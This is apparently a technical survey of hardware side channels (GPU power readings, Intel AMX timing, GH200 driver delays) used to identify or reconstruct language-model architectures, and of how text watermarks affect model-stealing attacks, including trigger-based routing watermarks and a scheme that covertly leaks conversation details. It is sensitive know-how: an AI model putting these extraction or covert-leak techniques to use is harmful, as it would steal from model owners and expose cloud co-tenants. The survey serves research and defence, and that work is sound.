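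However, the spy has to know the routine well. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) points out that these cache attacks depend on particular machine learning libraries, and a large language model does most of its matrix multiplication on GPUs anyway.

DeepSniffer, from the same period, also reconstructed the network's architecture, but from memory traffic. A GPU reads and writes a characteristic amount of data in each step of a network, so the researchers trained a model to translate a sequence of these amounts into a sequence of layers. An observer can get the amounts by tapping the memory bus, the wires between the chip and its memory, but that requires physical access. An observer limited to software needs some other leak.

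Nvidia's profiling counters, which record how busy different parts of a GPU are, once provided such a leak. Earlier attackers read them from a program running on the same GPU. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, newer GPUs often disable these counters or reserve them for administrators, so the team looked for a signal that ordinary users could still read.

### Energon: reading the GPU's own power meter

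That signal comes from nvidia-smi, a monitoring tool for Nvidia GPUs that reports power draw and temperature to any user. Chaudhuri and colleagues took seven readings a second, while ModelSpy, the radio attack by Xiao and colleagues, used 10,000 samples a second to tell layers apart. A language model that generates a token every 20 milliseconds would produce about seven tokens between nvidia-smi readings, so the readings are far too infrequent to distinguish individual layers. They can still show the average load a model puts on the GPU and how quickly the chip heats up.

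The main experiments used an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. The researchers ran each model continuously for two minutes, which gave about 840 readings each of power and temperature. They made 100 recordings per model, trained a small neural network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

The researchers first targeted nine translation models they had built themselves, with between 6 and 48 layers and between 8 and 32 attention heads, which are the units that work in parallel inside an attention step. The classifier always got the number of heads right. Given the number of heads, it got the number of layers right every time for models with 8 or 32 heads, and 96.25% of the time for those with 16.

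They then tested eight published language models from four families, the largest with about three billion parameters. The classifier identified the right family 89% of the time on average. Two further classifiers, one for Google's T5 models and one for Meta's, identified the right model within the family every time. On eight published image models, the average accuracy for identifying the family was 84.75%.

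These figures measure how well the classifier identifies a model, although Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the result as extracting architectural details. The four T5 models all have different numbers of heads, so recognising the model is enough to determine its number of heads. The researchers did not test the classifier on a depth that was missing from its training data. Four of the eight language models belong to the T5 family, so a program that always answered "T5" would be right about the family half the time.

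An earlier test on a laptop GPU came closer to reconstruction. During a single translation, the power rose in steps, with more steps for models with more layers. If this held in general, an observer could count the layers of an unfamiliar model. But Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the steps to the model generating one word at a time. If so, a longer sentence should also produce more steps.

The recording conditions also helped. The researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, so it always warmed up from the same temperature. A GPU in a busy service stays hot. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that an attacker wouldn't need the cooling, because a service runs the same model continuously. That may be true for power, but once the temperature has levelled off, an attacker can no longer learn anything from how fast it rises.

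Other programs running on the GPU reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Average accuracy for the family was still about 89% with a matrix multiplication running alongside the model, and only slightly lower with three or four background programs. These tests are weaker evidence about customers on a divided GPU. *Energon* considers a GPU that a cloud company has split using Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an Nvidia feature that gives each customer separate cores and memory. The A40 doesn't support MIG, so the tests probably ran several programs on one undivided chip. The argument that the method would also work on a divided GPU is that the chip still has only one set of physical sensors, which measures all customers' activity together. Nvidia told the researchers that operators should turn these readings off for security-sensitive uses, including MIG.

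### THOR: timing Intel's matrix unit

*THOR* examines a different kind of chip, recent Intel server processors, which include a unit called AMX that multiplies matrices. Dizani and colleagues found that AMX works faster when the numbers include many zeros, so its timing gives a clue to how many there are. A program with 1,000 multiplications took about 54,000 processor cycles when none of the numbers were zeros, 46,000 when half were, and 39,000 when all were.

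An attacker can use this to find out which of a network's weights are zero. A weight of zero gives zero whatever the input, so changing that input from zero to another number doesn't affect the running time. If the weight isn't zero, the same change makes the multiplication slower. The attacker can't time one weight separately from the others, so the attack has to test many at once:

1. The attacker sends an input with a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, and then the opposite pattern.
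2. If one of the two is clearly slower, it probably had more of its non-zero inputs on non-zero weights. The attacker notes which positions were non-zero in the slower pattern.
3. After many rounds, the positions with non-zero weights have been non-zero in the slower pattern noticeably more than half the time. For positions where the weight is zero, the proportion is close to half.

The attack found every zero weight within 50 minutes in a single-layer network with 64 weights. After five minutes, the attacker had 60% of the weights right. The attack did not reveal the values of the other weights or anything about the architecture, which it assumed to be a single layer.

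At 64 weights in 50 minutes, checking a model with a billion weights would take around 1,500 years. The attacker also chose the numbers that went into the layer, which a language model's user can't do. Dizani and colleagues could measure the difference clearly only when the AMX unit had been idle between multiplications. A server with a steady stream of requests would probably keep the unit too busy for the attack to work.

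### PAGE404: watching data move between memories

*PAGE404* is the most relevant of these attacks to shared clouds, because the researchers tested it across the partitions meant to keep customers apart. They targeted Nvidia's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU, each with its own memory, in one module. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, but its own is faster, so the machine moves data into the GPU's memory if the GPU uses it often.

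Hardware counters track how many times the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory. After 256 reads, the driver (the software that manages the GPU) moves a 64-kilobyte block called a page into the GPU's memory. MIG gives each customer separate cores and memory on the GPU, but on this machine all customers share the driver. If one customer's program keeps the driver busy, another customer's page has to wait.

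The spy program uses this delay as its signal. It reads one of its own pages 256 times to trigger a move, then keeps reading until the reads become faster, which means the page has arrived. On an idle machine this takes another 20 to 30 reads. If it takes longer, another program was probably starting up, reserving memory or otherwise using the driver. The spy program then repeats the measurement on a fresh page, about 2,500 times a second.

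Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded each of 20 open language models 100 times in this way, for 48 seconds each time. The largest model had about three billion parameters. Their best classifier identified the model with about 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. This is again identification from a list, though they call it fingerprinting an architecture. The recordings don't directly give a model's depth or width.

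The result also depends heavily on timing. The driver does a lot of work when a program starts and loads a model, and the example traces that distinguish the models show this phase. A commercial server may load a model once and then run it for days, so the spy would have to be on the machine at the right moment. Services that load a model only when a customer requests it would give the spy more chances.

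To see whether the fingerprints carry over to another machine, the researchers trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 from Lambda, a commercial cloud company. The two machines had different driver versions. Accuracy fell to 72%, still far better than guessing. This test used only the loading phase. The researchers rescaled the measurements for each machine separately, so an attacker would need multiple recordings from the target's machine, or one like it, to do the same.

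The spy could also estimate the total number of tokens in a prompt and its answer by detecting when the program shut down after answering. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the average error was 4.6. This method would not work on a server that keeps running, or one that answers several people at once. The model was also unusually slow in this experiment, taking about 40 seconds to generate 128 tokens, which made differences in length easy to measure.

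Nvidia acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It described the leak as coarse-grained and said untrusted customers don't share NVLink, the connection between the processor and the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack requires only a shared driver, not a shared connection. They are probably right about the mechanism, since most of the delay they measured came from software. But Nvidia's term "coarse-grained" is also fair for a signal that reveals which of 20 models someone has loaded.

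Giving each customer a separate driver might not stop such leaks. Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention another attack, *MIGraine*, that worked between customers on a system with separate drivers. Nvidia offers separate drivers on some machines, but not yet on those with Arm processors, such as the GH200.

### What the experiments take for granted

Most of these attacks begin by profiling known models on similar hardware. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) call existing methods highly platform dependent in *SoK*, their review of physical attacks on neural networks. ModelSpy, for example, was much less accurate when the target GPU came from a different series.

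A co-tenant can do this profiling more easily than someone with an antenna, because they can rent an identical machine from the same company. But both language-model attacks from the same machine need recordings of the target model itself, and an attacker can't rent a copy of a proprietary model that exists only on its owner's servers, so neither attack could recover its architecture. At best, an attacker might notice that the model's signal resembles that of a known model.

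The attacker also has to know roughly what software the target uses. Many serving programs merge consecutive steps of a network to save time, so two layers can leave a single pattern. Xiao and colleagues suggest treating common combinations as separate layer types. In their tests, merging reduced accuracy slightly, and most of the loss came from ModelSpy sometimes getting a normalisation step wrong. This solution works for well-known software, but a company that writes its own serving program may merge steps in ways an outsider has never seen.

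Batching need not prevent an observer from counting layers, because all the requests in a batch go through the first layer together, then the second, and so on. A model with 64 layers still produces 64 blocks of work in each pass, whether it is serving one customer or a hundred. This is why ModelSpy doesn't need to know the batch size.

Batching interferes with any measurement that depends on how long a block lasts. Serving programs constantly add requests to the batch and remove finished ones, and may process one customer's prompt in the same pass as other customers' output tokens. If the work in a pass doubles, the observer can't tell from the duration alone whether the model is wider than they thought or the batch has grown. The observer could compare layers within one pass, since they all share the same batch, but this only gives ratios.

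Another assumption is that the target is the only neural network on the chip. The background tests in *Energon* suggest that identification can still work when some other workloads share the chip. Reconstruction is likely to be more easily disrupted, because if two language models take turns on a GPU, the observer has to work out which blocks belong to which model before counting them.

The need for repeated recordings is a much smaller obstacle. A popular service runs the same model millions of times a day, so an observer with a suitable sensor would soon have more data than any of these researchers collected.

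### A large model on many GPUs

Several experiments used data-centre hardware. Energon used a data-centre GPU, THOR a server processor, and PAGE404 two GH200 machines in working clouds. The experiments are less representative of large commercial models. None of the power, radio or same-machine experiments recovered the architecture of a language model that was spread over several GPUs or serving ordinary customers.

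Splitting a model across GPUs changes what any single GPU reveals, and the change depends on how the operator splits it. Suppose an operator splits a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 across eight GPUs.

- **Splitting by layers.** Each GPU holds eight consecutive layers. An observer who records one GPU would see a model with a depth of 8 instead of 64.
- **Splitting within layers.** Each GPU computes an eighth of every layer. The observer can count all 64 layers, but each seems to hold only an eighth of its real parameters. Since the number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width, an observer who didn't know about the split would infer a width of 8,192/√8, or about 2,900.
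- **Splitting by experts.** In a mixture-of-experts model, each GPU can hold a different set of experts. How much work it does in a layer then depends on where the router sends the tokens, so identical layers can look different from one pass to the next.

Large services often combine these methods. An observer could correct for the arrangement, but would have to discover it first. Xiao and colleagues mention only the first kind of split. They suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of individual GPUs, but leave this to future work.

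Neighbouring machines also interfere with an antenna. If signals from 71 other GPUs reach it as strongly as the target's and are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and together are about √71, or 8.4, times as strong as the target's. An observer could reduce this noise to a tenth of the target's signal by averaging about 7,100 passes, which would take under two and a half minutes at 50 tokens per second.

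In practice it would be much harder than this suggests. Averaging only works if the observer can line up the passes, which is difficult because the start of each pass is buried in noise and its duration changes with the batch. Neighbouring hardware may well be running the same model, in which case its signals would have the same pattern as the target's at slightly different times, and averaging might not remove them. Metal racks would weaken the signal further. Xiao and colleagues tested wood, concrete and glass, but not a room full of metal cabinets.

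A large model may leave no room for a co-tenant on the same hardware. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB, so they wouldn't fit in half of a 96 GB GPU. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fill eight such GPUs and part of a ninth even at half a byte each. A company that needs whole machines for one model has little reason to share them with anyone else.

Smaller models are more exposed. A business that runs a fine-tuned open model on a rented share of a GPU is close to the situation in *PAGE404*, where identifying the model is enough to give an attacker the full architecture. Xiao and colleagues point to computers outside data centres, such as roadside equipment for self-driving cars, which an attacker could approach without entering a guarded building. Their main scenario is an attacker dressed as a maintenance worker who walks past an AI company's office.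 A developer's workstation, with one GPU and one model, would resemble their test set-up much more than a server hall would.

### Do the attacks scale, and do insiders need them?

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist who works on these attacks, assessed the field in *Spilling the Neural Tea* (2026), a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He thinks no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of a large language model, and that full recovery may be too ambitious even for smaller models. THOR's rate of 77 weights an hour supports his view. He suggests that attackers aim for rougher information, such as which weights are zero, and use it to help train a copy of the model.

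Rakin is much more optimistic about architecture, which he says attackers have already recovered from caches, memory traffic and GPUs. But he also says that most applications use some version of a model from an existing pool, so finding the architecture often means recognising it. This is a good argument about companies that deploy open models, but it doesn't apply to the developers of new frontier models, whose designs aren't in any pool. Rakin also expects newer GPUs to require new attack techniques.

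Other researchers worry more about who has access than about the technique. The research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues) in 2024. A follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways to steal the ideas behind the models, including side channels. It counts new architectures among the ideas worth protecting. It also argues that a slow or narrow leak matters more for ideas than for weights, because a few lines of code or a diagram can be enough to convey a valuable idea.

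This argument fits the evidence on side channels fairly well, since a model's depth and width are only a few numbers. But many of the ideas RAND has in mind would not show up in a power trace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human feedback, a technique that greatly improved chatbots, which changes a model's weights but can leave its architecture unchanged. A new type of layer might leave a new pattern, but an observer who had never seen one wouldn't know what the pattern meant.

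Insiders avoid most of the obstacles that outsiders face. A data-centre technician can get close to the hardware, and staff who monitor the machines may already see the power readings that Energon relies on, for every GPU that a model uses. They might also know how the operator has split the model. The company that owns the machine has even more control. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on a network inside an SGX enclave, an area of memory that Intel processors protect even from the operating system. The attack recovered weights and biases from the order of the network's memory accesses alone, but the network ran on a version of TensorFlow for very small devices.

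RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends special facilities with restricted physical access for models that need protection from the most capable states. For other threats, an insider often has easier options than a side channel. For example, an employee might find it simpler to look up the number of layers in a configuration file than to smuggle a radio receiver into a server hall. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about people, including employees who give away too much in conversation. They also rated exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees as feasible routes even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000.

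## Can a watermark in the output give away the model behind it?

A watermark is part of the text, so an observer can study it without access to the hardware. The usual kind changes only how the system picks each token after the model has computed its probabilities. It therefore can't reveal more about the architecture than those probabilities do, although it can make them easier or harder to learn. The main exceptions are watermarks that slow down generation and those that developers train into the model itself.

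### How the main watermarks choose tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green list. Before each new token, the system uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which marks a fraction γ of the vocabulary as green. The system then adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + δ if token i is green, and z′ᵢ = zᵢ if it is not

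With δ = 2, the watermark makes each green token about 7.4 (e²) times as likely relative to the others. If the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If a token that isn't green starts with a probability of 99.9%, its probability falls only to 99.3%, so the watermark rarely forces a bad choice.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If n of T tokens are green, the test score is

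s = (n − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

In one of the paper's examples, γ is 1/4 and the text has 36 tokens. A text without a watermark would have about nine green tokens, but this one has 28, which gives it a score of about 7.3. The paper classes a text as watermarked if it scores above 4, a threshold that would wrongly flag about three in 100,000 texts without a watermark. With δ = 2 and γ = 1/2, this test detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages from a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

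The seed can also come from several previous tokens, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) includes a version that uses no previous tokens, so the green list is always the same.

Gumbel sampling leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. Bahri and Wieting (2024), in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, attribute the idea to Aaronson. The system uses the key and the recent tokens to give every token i in the vocabulary a number uᵢ between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest value of

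uᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the token's probability. For example:

| Token | Probability p | Keyed number u | u^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The system picks B here, although A is more likely. Over many values of u, it picks each token exactly in proportion to the probability the model gives it. The detector computes u for each token in a text and checks whether the values are unusually high.

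Google uses a third method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tournament. With three rounds, for example, the system draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them up. A keyed function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair wins, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again and scored with a new function in each round, and the last one left becomes the next token.

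The effect of one round on a token x follows from these rules:

p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − S)

Here g(x) is the token's score and S is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. If two tokens each have a 50% chance and only one scores 1, that token's probability rises to 75%. Averaged over all possible scores, p′(x) equals p(x), so the watermark doesn't favour any token in the long run. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds. Drawing all the candidates for 30 rounds would take about a billion samples per token, but a program can instead apply the formula to the whole vocabulary 30 times.

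### What watermarked text can carry

In all three schemes, the model first computes its probabilities, and the watermark then combines them with a key to pick a token. Any conclusions about the architecture are inferences from this mechanism, not published findings.

Let A be the architecture, D the full set of probabilities the model would give for every possible prompt, K the key and Y the watermarked text. If the operator chose the key independently of the architecture, A can affect Y only through D. A standard theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

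I(A; Y, K) ≤ I(A; D)

where I(A; D) is the amount of information, in bits, that D contains about A. Even an observer who has the key can't learn more about the architecture from the text than from the probabilities themselves.

This guarantee is weak because the probabilities contain a lot of information about the model. Because of the softmax bottleneck, someone with enough full lists of logits can work out the model's width exactly. An ordinary customer sees only samples from D, and a watermark can change how much each sample reveals.

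Gumbel sampling can make the samples almost useless. If the keyed numbers depend only on the last few tokens, a repeated prompt gets the same first token every time, but NightVision needs thousands of different answers to each prompt to estimate the width. Tournament sampling keeps some randomness, but Dathathri and colleagues found that both methods make repeated responses less diverse. They also describe an option that skips the watermark when the same recent tokens appeared in an earlier response, which would make repeated prompts useful to an observer again.

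A watermark can also make samples more informative, at least to someone with the key. Suppose a model is choosing between tokens A and B, and the observer wants to know p, the probability of A. Under Gumbel sampling, the system picks A whenever p is larger than

t = ln u_A / (ln u_A + ln u_B)

An observer who knows the two keyed numbers can calculate this threshold, so each answer shows whether p is above or below a known value. After 10,000 answers with different thresholds, the observer would know p to within about 0.02 percentage points. With ordinary sampling, the typical error would be about half a percentage point if p is near 50%.

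This would require a service that uses new keyed numbers each time it receives the same prompt. According to Bahri and Wieting, some schemes do something similar by stepping through a fixed secret sequence instead of using the recent tokens. The observer would still need the key, which the operator has good reason to keep secret.

An undetectable watermark can't help an observer estimate the model's architecture if they lack the key and have realistic computing power. If a program could estimate the architecture noticeably better from watermarked text than from ordinary text, its success rate could be used to detect the watermark, but by definition no efficient test can do that without the key.

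The information argument fails if the key depends on the architecture. For example, if a company uses one key for its large model and another for its small one, an observer who learned to tell the two patterns apart would know which model had answered, even without understanding either pattern. The company can avoid this by using the same key for both models, or by changing keys on a schedule unrelated to the models.

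### A green list and the width of a model

A green list changes the logits, so it could affect attacks that find a model's width d from the rank of its logit matrix. This depends on whether the list changes from prompt to prompt.

A list that stays the same adds the same column of numbers b to every column of the matrix. This can raise the rank by at most one, from d to d + 1. The tiny model from the earlier example, with a width of 2, shows why. Suppose tokens A and C are always green, δ is 2, and a fourth prompt produces the vector (1, 1):

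| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (green) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C (green) | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | −1 | 7 | 1 |

Row C is still the sum of rows A and B. Row D used to be twice row A minus row B, but now it is 4 less than that, which makes the rank 3 instead of 2. Every column contains the same bias, so the observer can easily remove it by subtracting the first column from each of the others, which brings the rank back to 2. For a model with a width of 4,096, an observer who skipped this step would get 4,097, only one too many.

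A list that changes with every prompt is much more disruptive. Suppose the green tokens are A and B for the first prompt, A and C for the second, B and D for the third, and C and D for the fourth. The rank is then 4, the highest possible with four tokens, so it reveals nothing about the width. In a real model, the random lists also add a pattern of nearly full rank.

The size of δ also matters, because observers look for a drop in the singular values and not for an exact rank. For a vocabulary of V tokens and n prompts, the singular values of the random part reach about

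δ × √(γ(1 − γ)) × (√V + √n)

apart from one larger value that comes from its average. With δ = 2, half the tokens green, 32,000 tokens and 10,000 prompts, this is about 280. If δ is only 0.1, it is about 14. Any of the model's own d dimensions with a much smaller singular value than this will be hard to see.

All of this assumes that the API reports log-probabilities after watermarking. If it reports the log-probabilities from before watermarking, the matrix is the same as without a watermark, and the watermark affects only which tokens the observer sees. With Gumbel sampling, the chosen token has a probability of 1 once the keyed numbers are fixed, so an API that reported the final probabilities would return a log-probability of zero for every chosen token.

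### Changing the logits to hide the width

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tested changes like these as a defence. They assumed that the attacker sees all the logits after the change, which is more than most APIs now provide. They collected logits from Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for 10,000 prompts of two random tokens each.

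Raising the logits of half the tokens by 0.1 left an obvious drop in the singular values at 4,096. Raising them by 0.5 reduced the drop to a slight bend, and raising them by 1 or 2 removed it. An increase of 2 has the same effect on the logits as a standard green list with δ = 2.

A normal green-list watermark wouldn't protect the width, however. Boyle and colleagues point out that if the list depends on the last few tokens, an attacker can end every prompt with the same ones. The list then stays the same and adds at most one to the rank. (They say a fixed bias leaves the rank unchanged, which is close enough in practice.) They therefore seed the noise with the model's final hidden vector, which is different for every prompt and can't be directly controlled by the attacker.

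Fresh noise for each request wouldn't work either, because an attacker could send the same prompt many times and average the results. About 40 repetitions were enough to defeat independent noise. When the noise is a fixed function of the hidden vector, repeating a prompt gives the same noise each time, so averaging doesn't remove it.

Two other ideas failed for less obvious reasons. Boyle and colleagues tried sorting the noise to give the largest values to the tokens with the largest logits, which keeps the tokens in the same order. But the order of the logits depends on the hidden vector, so the sorted noise alone revealed the width. Multiplying the logits by random factors damaged the text and still left the width visible.

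Their preferred defence first applies the softplus function, ln(1 + e^(αz)), to each logit z, where α is a random number between 1 and 4 for each prompt. It then adds Gaussian noise to a quarter of the tokens. The table compares it with some of the alternatives. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another model, so lower is better.

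| Change to the logits | Hid the width | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 57.8% | 3.40 |
| Add 2 to half the tokens | yes | 49.3% | 4.49 |
| Add 1 to a quarter of the tokens | yes | 54.6% | 3.73 |
| Add Gaussian noise to a quarter of the tokens | yes | 55.3% | 3.58 |
| Softplus only | no | 57.8% | 3.26 |
| Softplus, then add 1 to a quarter of the tokens | no | 56.7% | 3.35 |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter of the tokens | yes | 56.6% | 3.37 |

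Softplus alone fails because an attacker can reverse it. Adding a constant afterwards makes this harder, but in one such test the researchers still got an estimate of about 3,600, only 12% too low. None of their attacks worked against softplus with Gaussian noise.

This defence probably harms the model's output more than the table suggests. Softplus barely changes which tokens rank highest, but it moves about half of the total probability from some tokens to others. It roughly multiplies large logits by α, which is like lowering the temperature, so the text would become less varied. The perplexity test would barely show this, because the researchers generated its text at a temperature of 0.1, where the model almost always picks its top token. Customers who rely on log-probabilities would also get much less accurate numbers.

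The purely additive versions may also fail against an attacker who collects more prompts. The real logits vary in only 4,096 directions, while the noise is about equally strong in all 32,000. With enough prompts, the 4,096 directions should stand out, even if each prompt has its own noise. The experiment used only about 2.4 prompts per dimension. This argument doesn't carry over directly to the softplus version, because softplus destroys the simple pattern in the logits. Boyle and colleagues say the softplus version's security needs more investigation.

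### Delays, vocabulary and certainty

The information argument applies to the text but not to its timing, which most watermarks barely change. When Dathathri and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter model on four of Google's AI chips, tournament sampling increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. Gumbel sampling added 0.26% and a green list 0.28%. The extra work doesn't increase with the size of the model, so the delay doesn't reveal depth or width. Like any constant delay, it also shouldn't affect NightVision's estimate of depth.

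Some watermarks add far more delay. Bahri and Wieting designed one for customers who can't see the model's probabilities. It requests several possible continuations, scores each with a secret key and returns one with a high score. If it requests 16 and the service generates them one after another, the text takes 16 times as long. An observer who estimated the model's size from its output speed would then overestimate its number of active parameters by a factor of up to 16.

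Combining a watermark with speculative decoding can also change how fast text is generated. Dathathri and colleagues describe two versions. The first keeps the watermark strong but may accept fewer of the small model's proposals, while the second keeps the usual acceptance rate but may weaken the watermark. With the first, the gaps between tokens could depend partly on the watermark, making them harder to interpret.

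A public detector could reveal a little about the model. Green lists are lists of tokens, so a detector has to split text in the same way as the model. If the operator publishes the detector's code and key, anyone can read off the vocabulary and its size V. Knowing V helps only a little with the parameter formula, since at a width of 4,096, the difference between a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and one of 128,000 is about 0.8 billion parameters.

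A watermark is also weaker when the model is more certain of the next token. With half the tokens green and δ = 2, about 88% of the chosen tokens are green when the model has many equally good options, but only 50% when it is completely certain. Larger models tend to be more certain, according to Dathathri and colleagues, so a weak watermark could be a sign that the model is large.

The strength of a watermark depends partly on how certain the model is of its next word, but it would be a very poor hint of the model's size. The prompt, the temperature and training on human feedback also affect certainty, and an observer can estimate certainty from ordinary samples without a watermark. Measuring the watermark's strength also requires the key, and the operator, who is most likely to have it, already knows the model's size.

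### Watermarks trained into the model

An inference-time watermark disappears if someone steals the weights and runs them with ordinary sampling. Some researchers therefore train the watermark into the model, though *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) says that such approaches are still relatively rare. The first step of the information argument doesn't help much with these watermarks. The text still can't reveal more than the model's probabilities do, but training in the watermark changes those probabilities, possibly in a way that depends on the architecture.

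*WoE Wrote It?* (Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) ties a watermark to the routing inside a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. It trains one chosen expert in each of three layers to favour tokens from a secret "green" list. The bias appears only when the router sends a token to one of these experts, so the pattern in the text follows the model's internal routing. To detect the watermark, the owner runs the suspect text through their own copy of the model, finds the positions where the chosen experts were active, and checks whether the next tokens are green more often than expected. Across eight models, this detected 92.5% of watermarked texts on average, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

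Reading this pattern requires both the secret seed and the owner's copy of the model, so anyone who can read it already knows the architecture. To everyone else, the watermark looks like a slight preference for some words in some contexts, with no obvious sign that experts cause it. The watermark also wouldn't hide the model's width, because the softmax bottleneck still applies.

PathMark, by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), controls the routing directly. The owner picks a secret trigger, such as an unusual string of symbols, and trains the router to send every token through chosen experts whenever the input starts with that trigger. The standard version uses two chosen experts in each of the last six MoE layers. Other inputs take their normal routes. An owner who has access to a suspect model's weights can check the routing. With the trigger, the chosen experts received 95.5% of the routing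 probability in a marked model, compared with 6.4% in an unmarked one.

The trigger can also slow the model down if the model's experts are split across several GPUs, which normally share the work roughly evenly. Suppose eight GPUs process 800 tokens and each token uses two experts. Each GPU then handles about 200 of the 1,600 expert computations. If the trigger sends every token to the same two experts, and these are on different GPUs, those two GPUs handle 800 computations each while the other six wait. This step takes about four times as long.

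The effect on the total time is much smaller, because the experts do only part of the work and only some layers have the watermark. Gao and colleagues measured it for Qwen1.5-MoE, a small MoE model from Alibaba, on eight GPUs:

| Layers with the watermark | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in latency | 8.0% | 10.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 19.1% |

This is a true timing side channel that the owner created on purpose. An owner who suspects that a company is running a stolen copy could send the company's service prompts with and without the trigger and compare the response times. A consistent delay would be evidence that the service runs the marked model. The test identifies the model but doesn't reveal its architecture, which the owner already knows.

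A customer without the trigger would see no delay. If the trigger became public, customers could learn from the delay that the model is an MoE with experts spread over several chips. They couldn't work out its depth, because the delay depends on how many layers the owner chose to mark and on where the operator placed the experts.

Gao and colleagues call the timing method exploratory, and they don't report how reliably it would work through a commercial API. The signal should disappear on a single GPU, because that GPU does all the work either way. On a busy service, other customers' requests could easily change response times by more than 19%, so the owner would need to alternate the two kinds of prompt many times. The owner can also avoid timing by training the model to give a specific answer only when the prompt contains the trigger. In 100 trials, the marked model always gave that answer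 and unmarked models never did.

Someone can also design a watermark to leak information. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) describes image watermarks that secretly carry private details from a user's conversation, which an attacker can read once the user shares the image. The designer could encode facts about the model instead. PathMark's standard version can store about 29 bits, more than enough for a model's depth and width, although it is meant to identify the owner.

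### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a watermark in text helps an observer estimate a model's depth, width or parameter count. In the closest study, *SoK: Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?*, Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of four language models had written a text, with and without watermarks. They tested seven watermarking schemes and eight types of classifier.

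Watermarks made the models easier to tell apart. The classifiers' F1 scores rose by between 2% and 31%, most of them to above 90%. The weakest classifier improved from 49% to 78%.

This doesn't show that the watermarks revealed anything about architecture. All four models had about seven billion parameters, so the experiment couldn't have detected a signal related to size. Their vocabularies also differ, so the same watermarking scheme can favour different words in each model, and a classifier can learn those preferences without learning anything about the layers. Some of the watermarks also damaged the text in distinctive ways. SemStamp, for example, raised average perplexity from 3.35 to 36.85, while a green list raised it only to 4.03.

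A more direct experiment would use models of different sizes from the same family that share a vocabulary and a set of keys. If a classifier could estimate an unfamiliar model's size better from watermarked text than from ordinary text, the watermark would make the architecture easier to infer. According to the information argument, an inference-time watermark could have this effect, but only if size already affected the model's probabilities.

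## How are watermarking schemes tested for leakage?

A tester might want to learn whether a service watermarks its text, which scheme and settings it uses, what the secret key is, or something about the model itself. Published tests mainly check whether there is a watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, also estimate some of the settings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compare methods that work out some of a key's effects, such as which tokens it favours, but not the key itself. None of these tests tries to estimate a model's depth, width or parameter count.

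*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for examining a single text instead of a service. The method uses a substitute model to help a third party judge, without the key, whether the text contains a watermark.

### Undetectability as a game

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines an undetectable watermark through a kind of game. A tester is given two boxes. The first contains the plain model, and the second contains either another copy of it or the watermarked version. The tester knows everything about the system except the secret key, and can send any prompts to either box, using earlier answers to choose later prompts. The tester then has to guess what is in the second box.

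The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient tester D,

|Pr(D guesses "watermarked" when it is) − Pr(D guesses "watermarked" when it isn't)| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which in this scheme is the key's length in bits, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of λ. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some power of λ. The standard is demanding because the tester can compare against the plain model, which an ordinary customer doesn't have.

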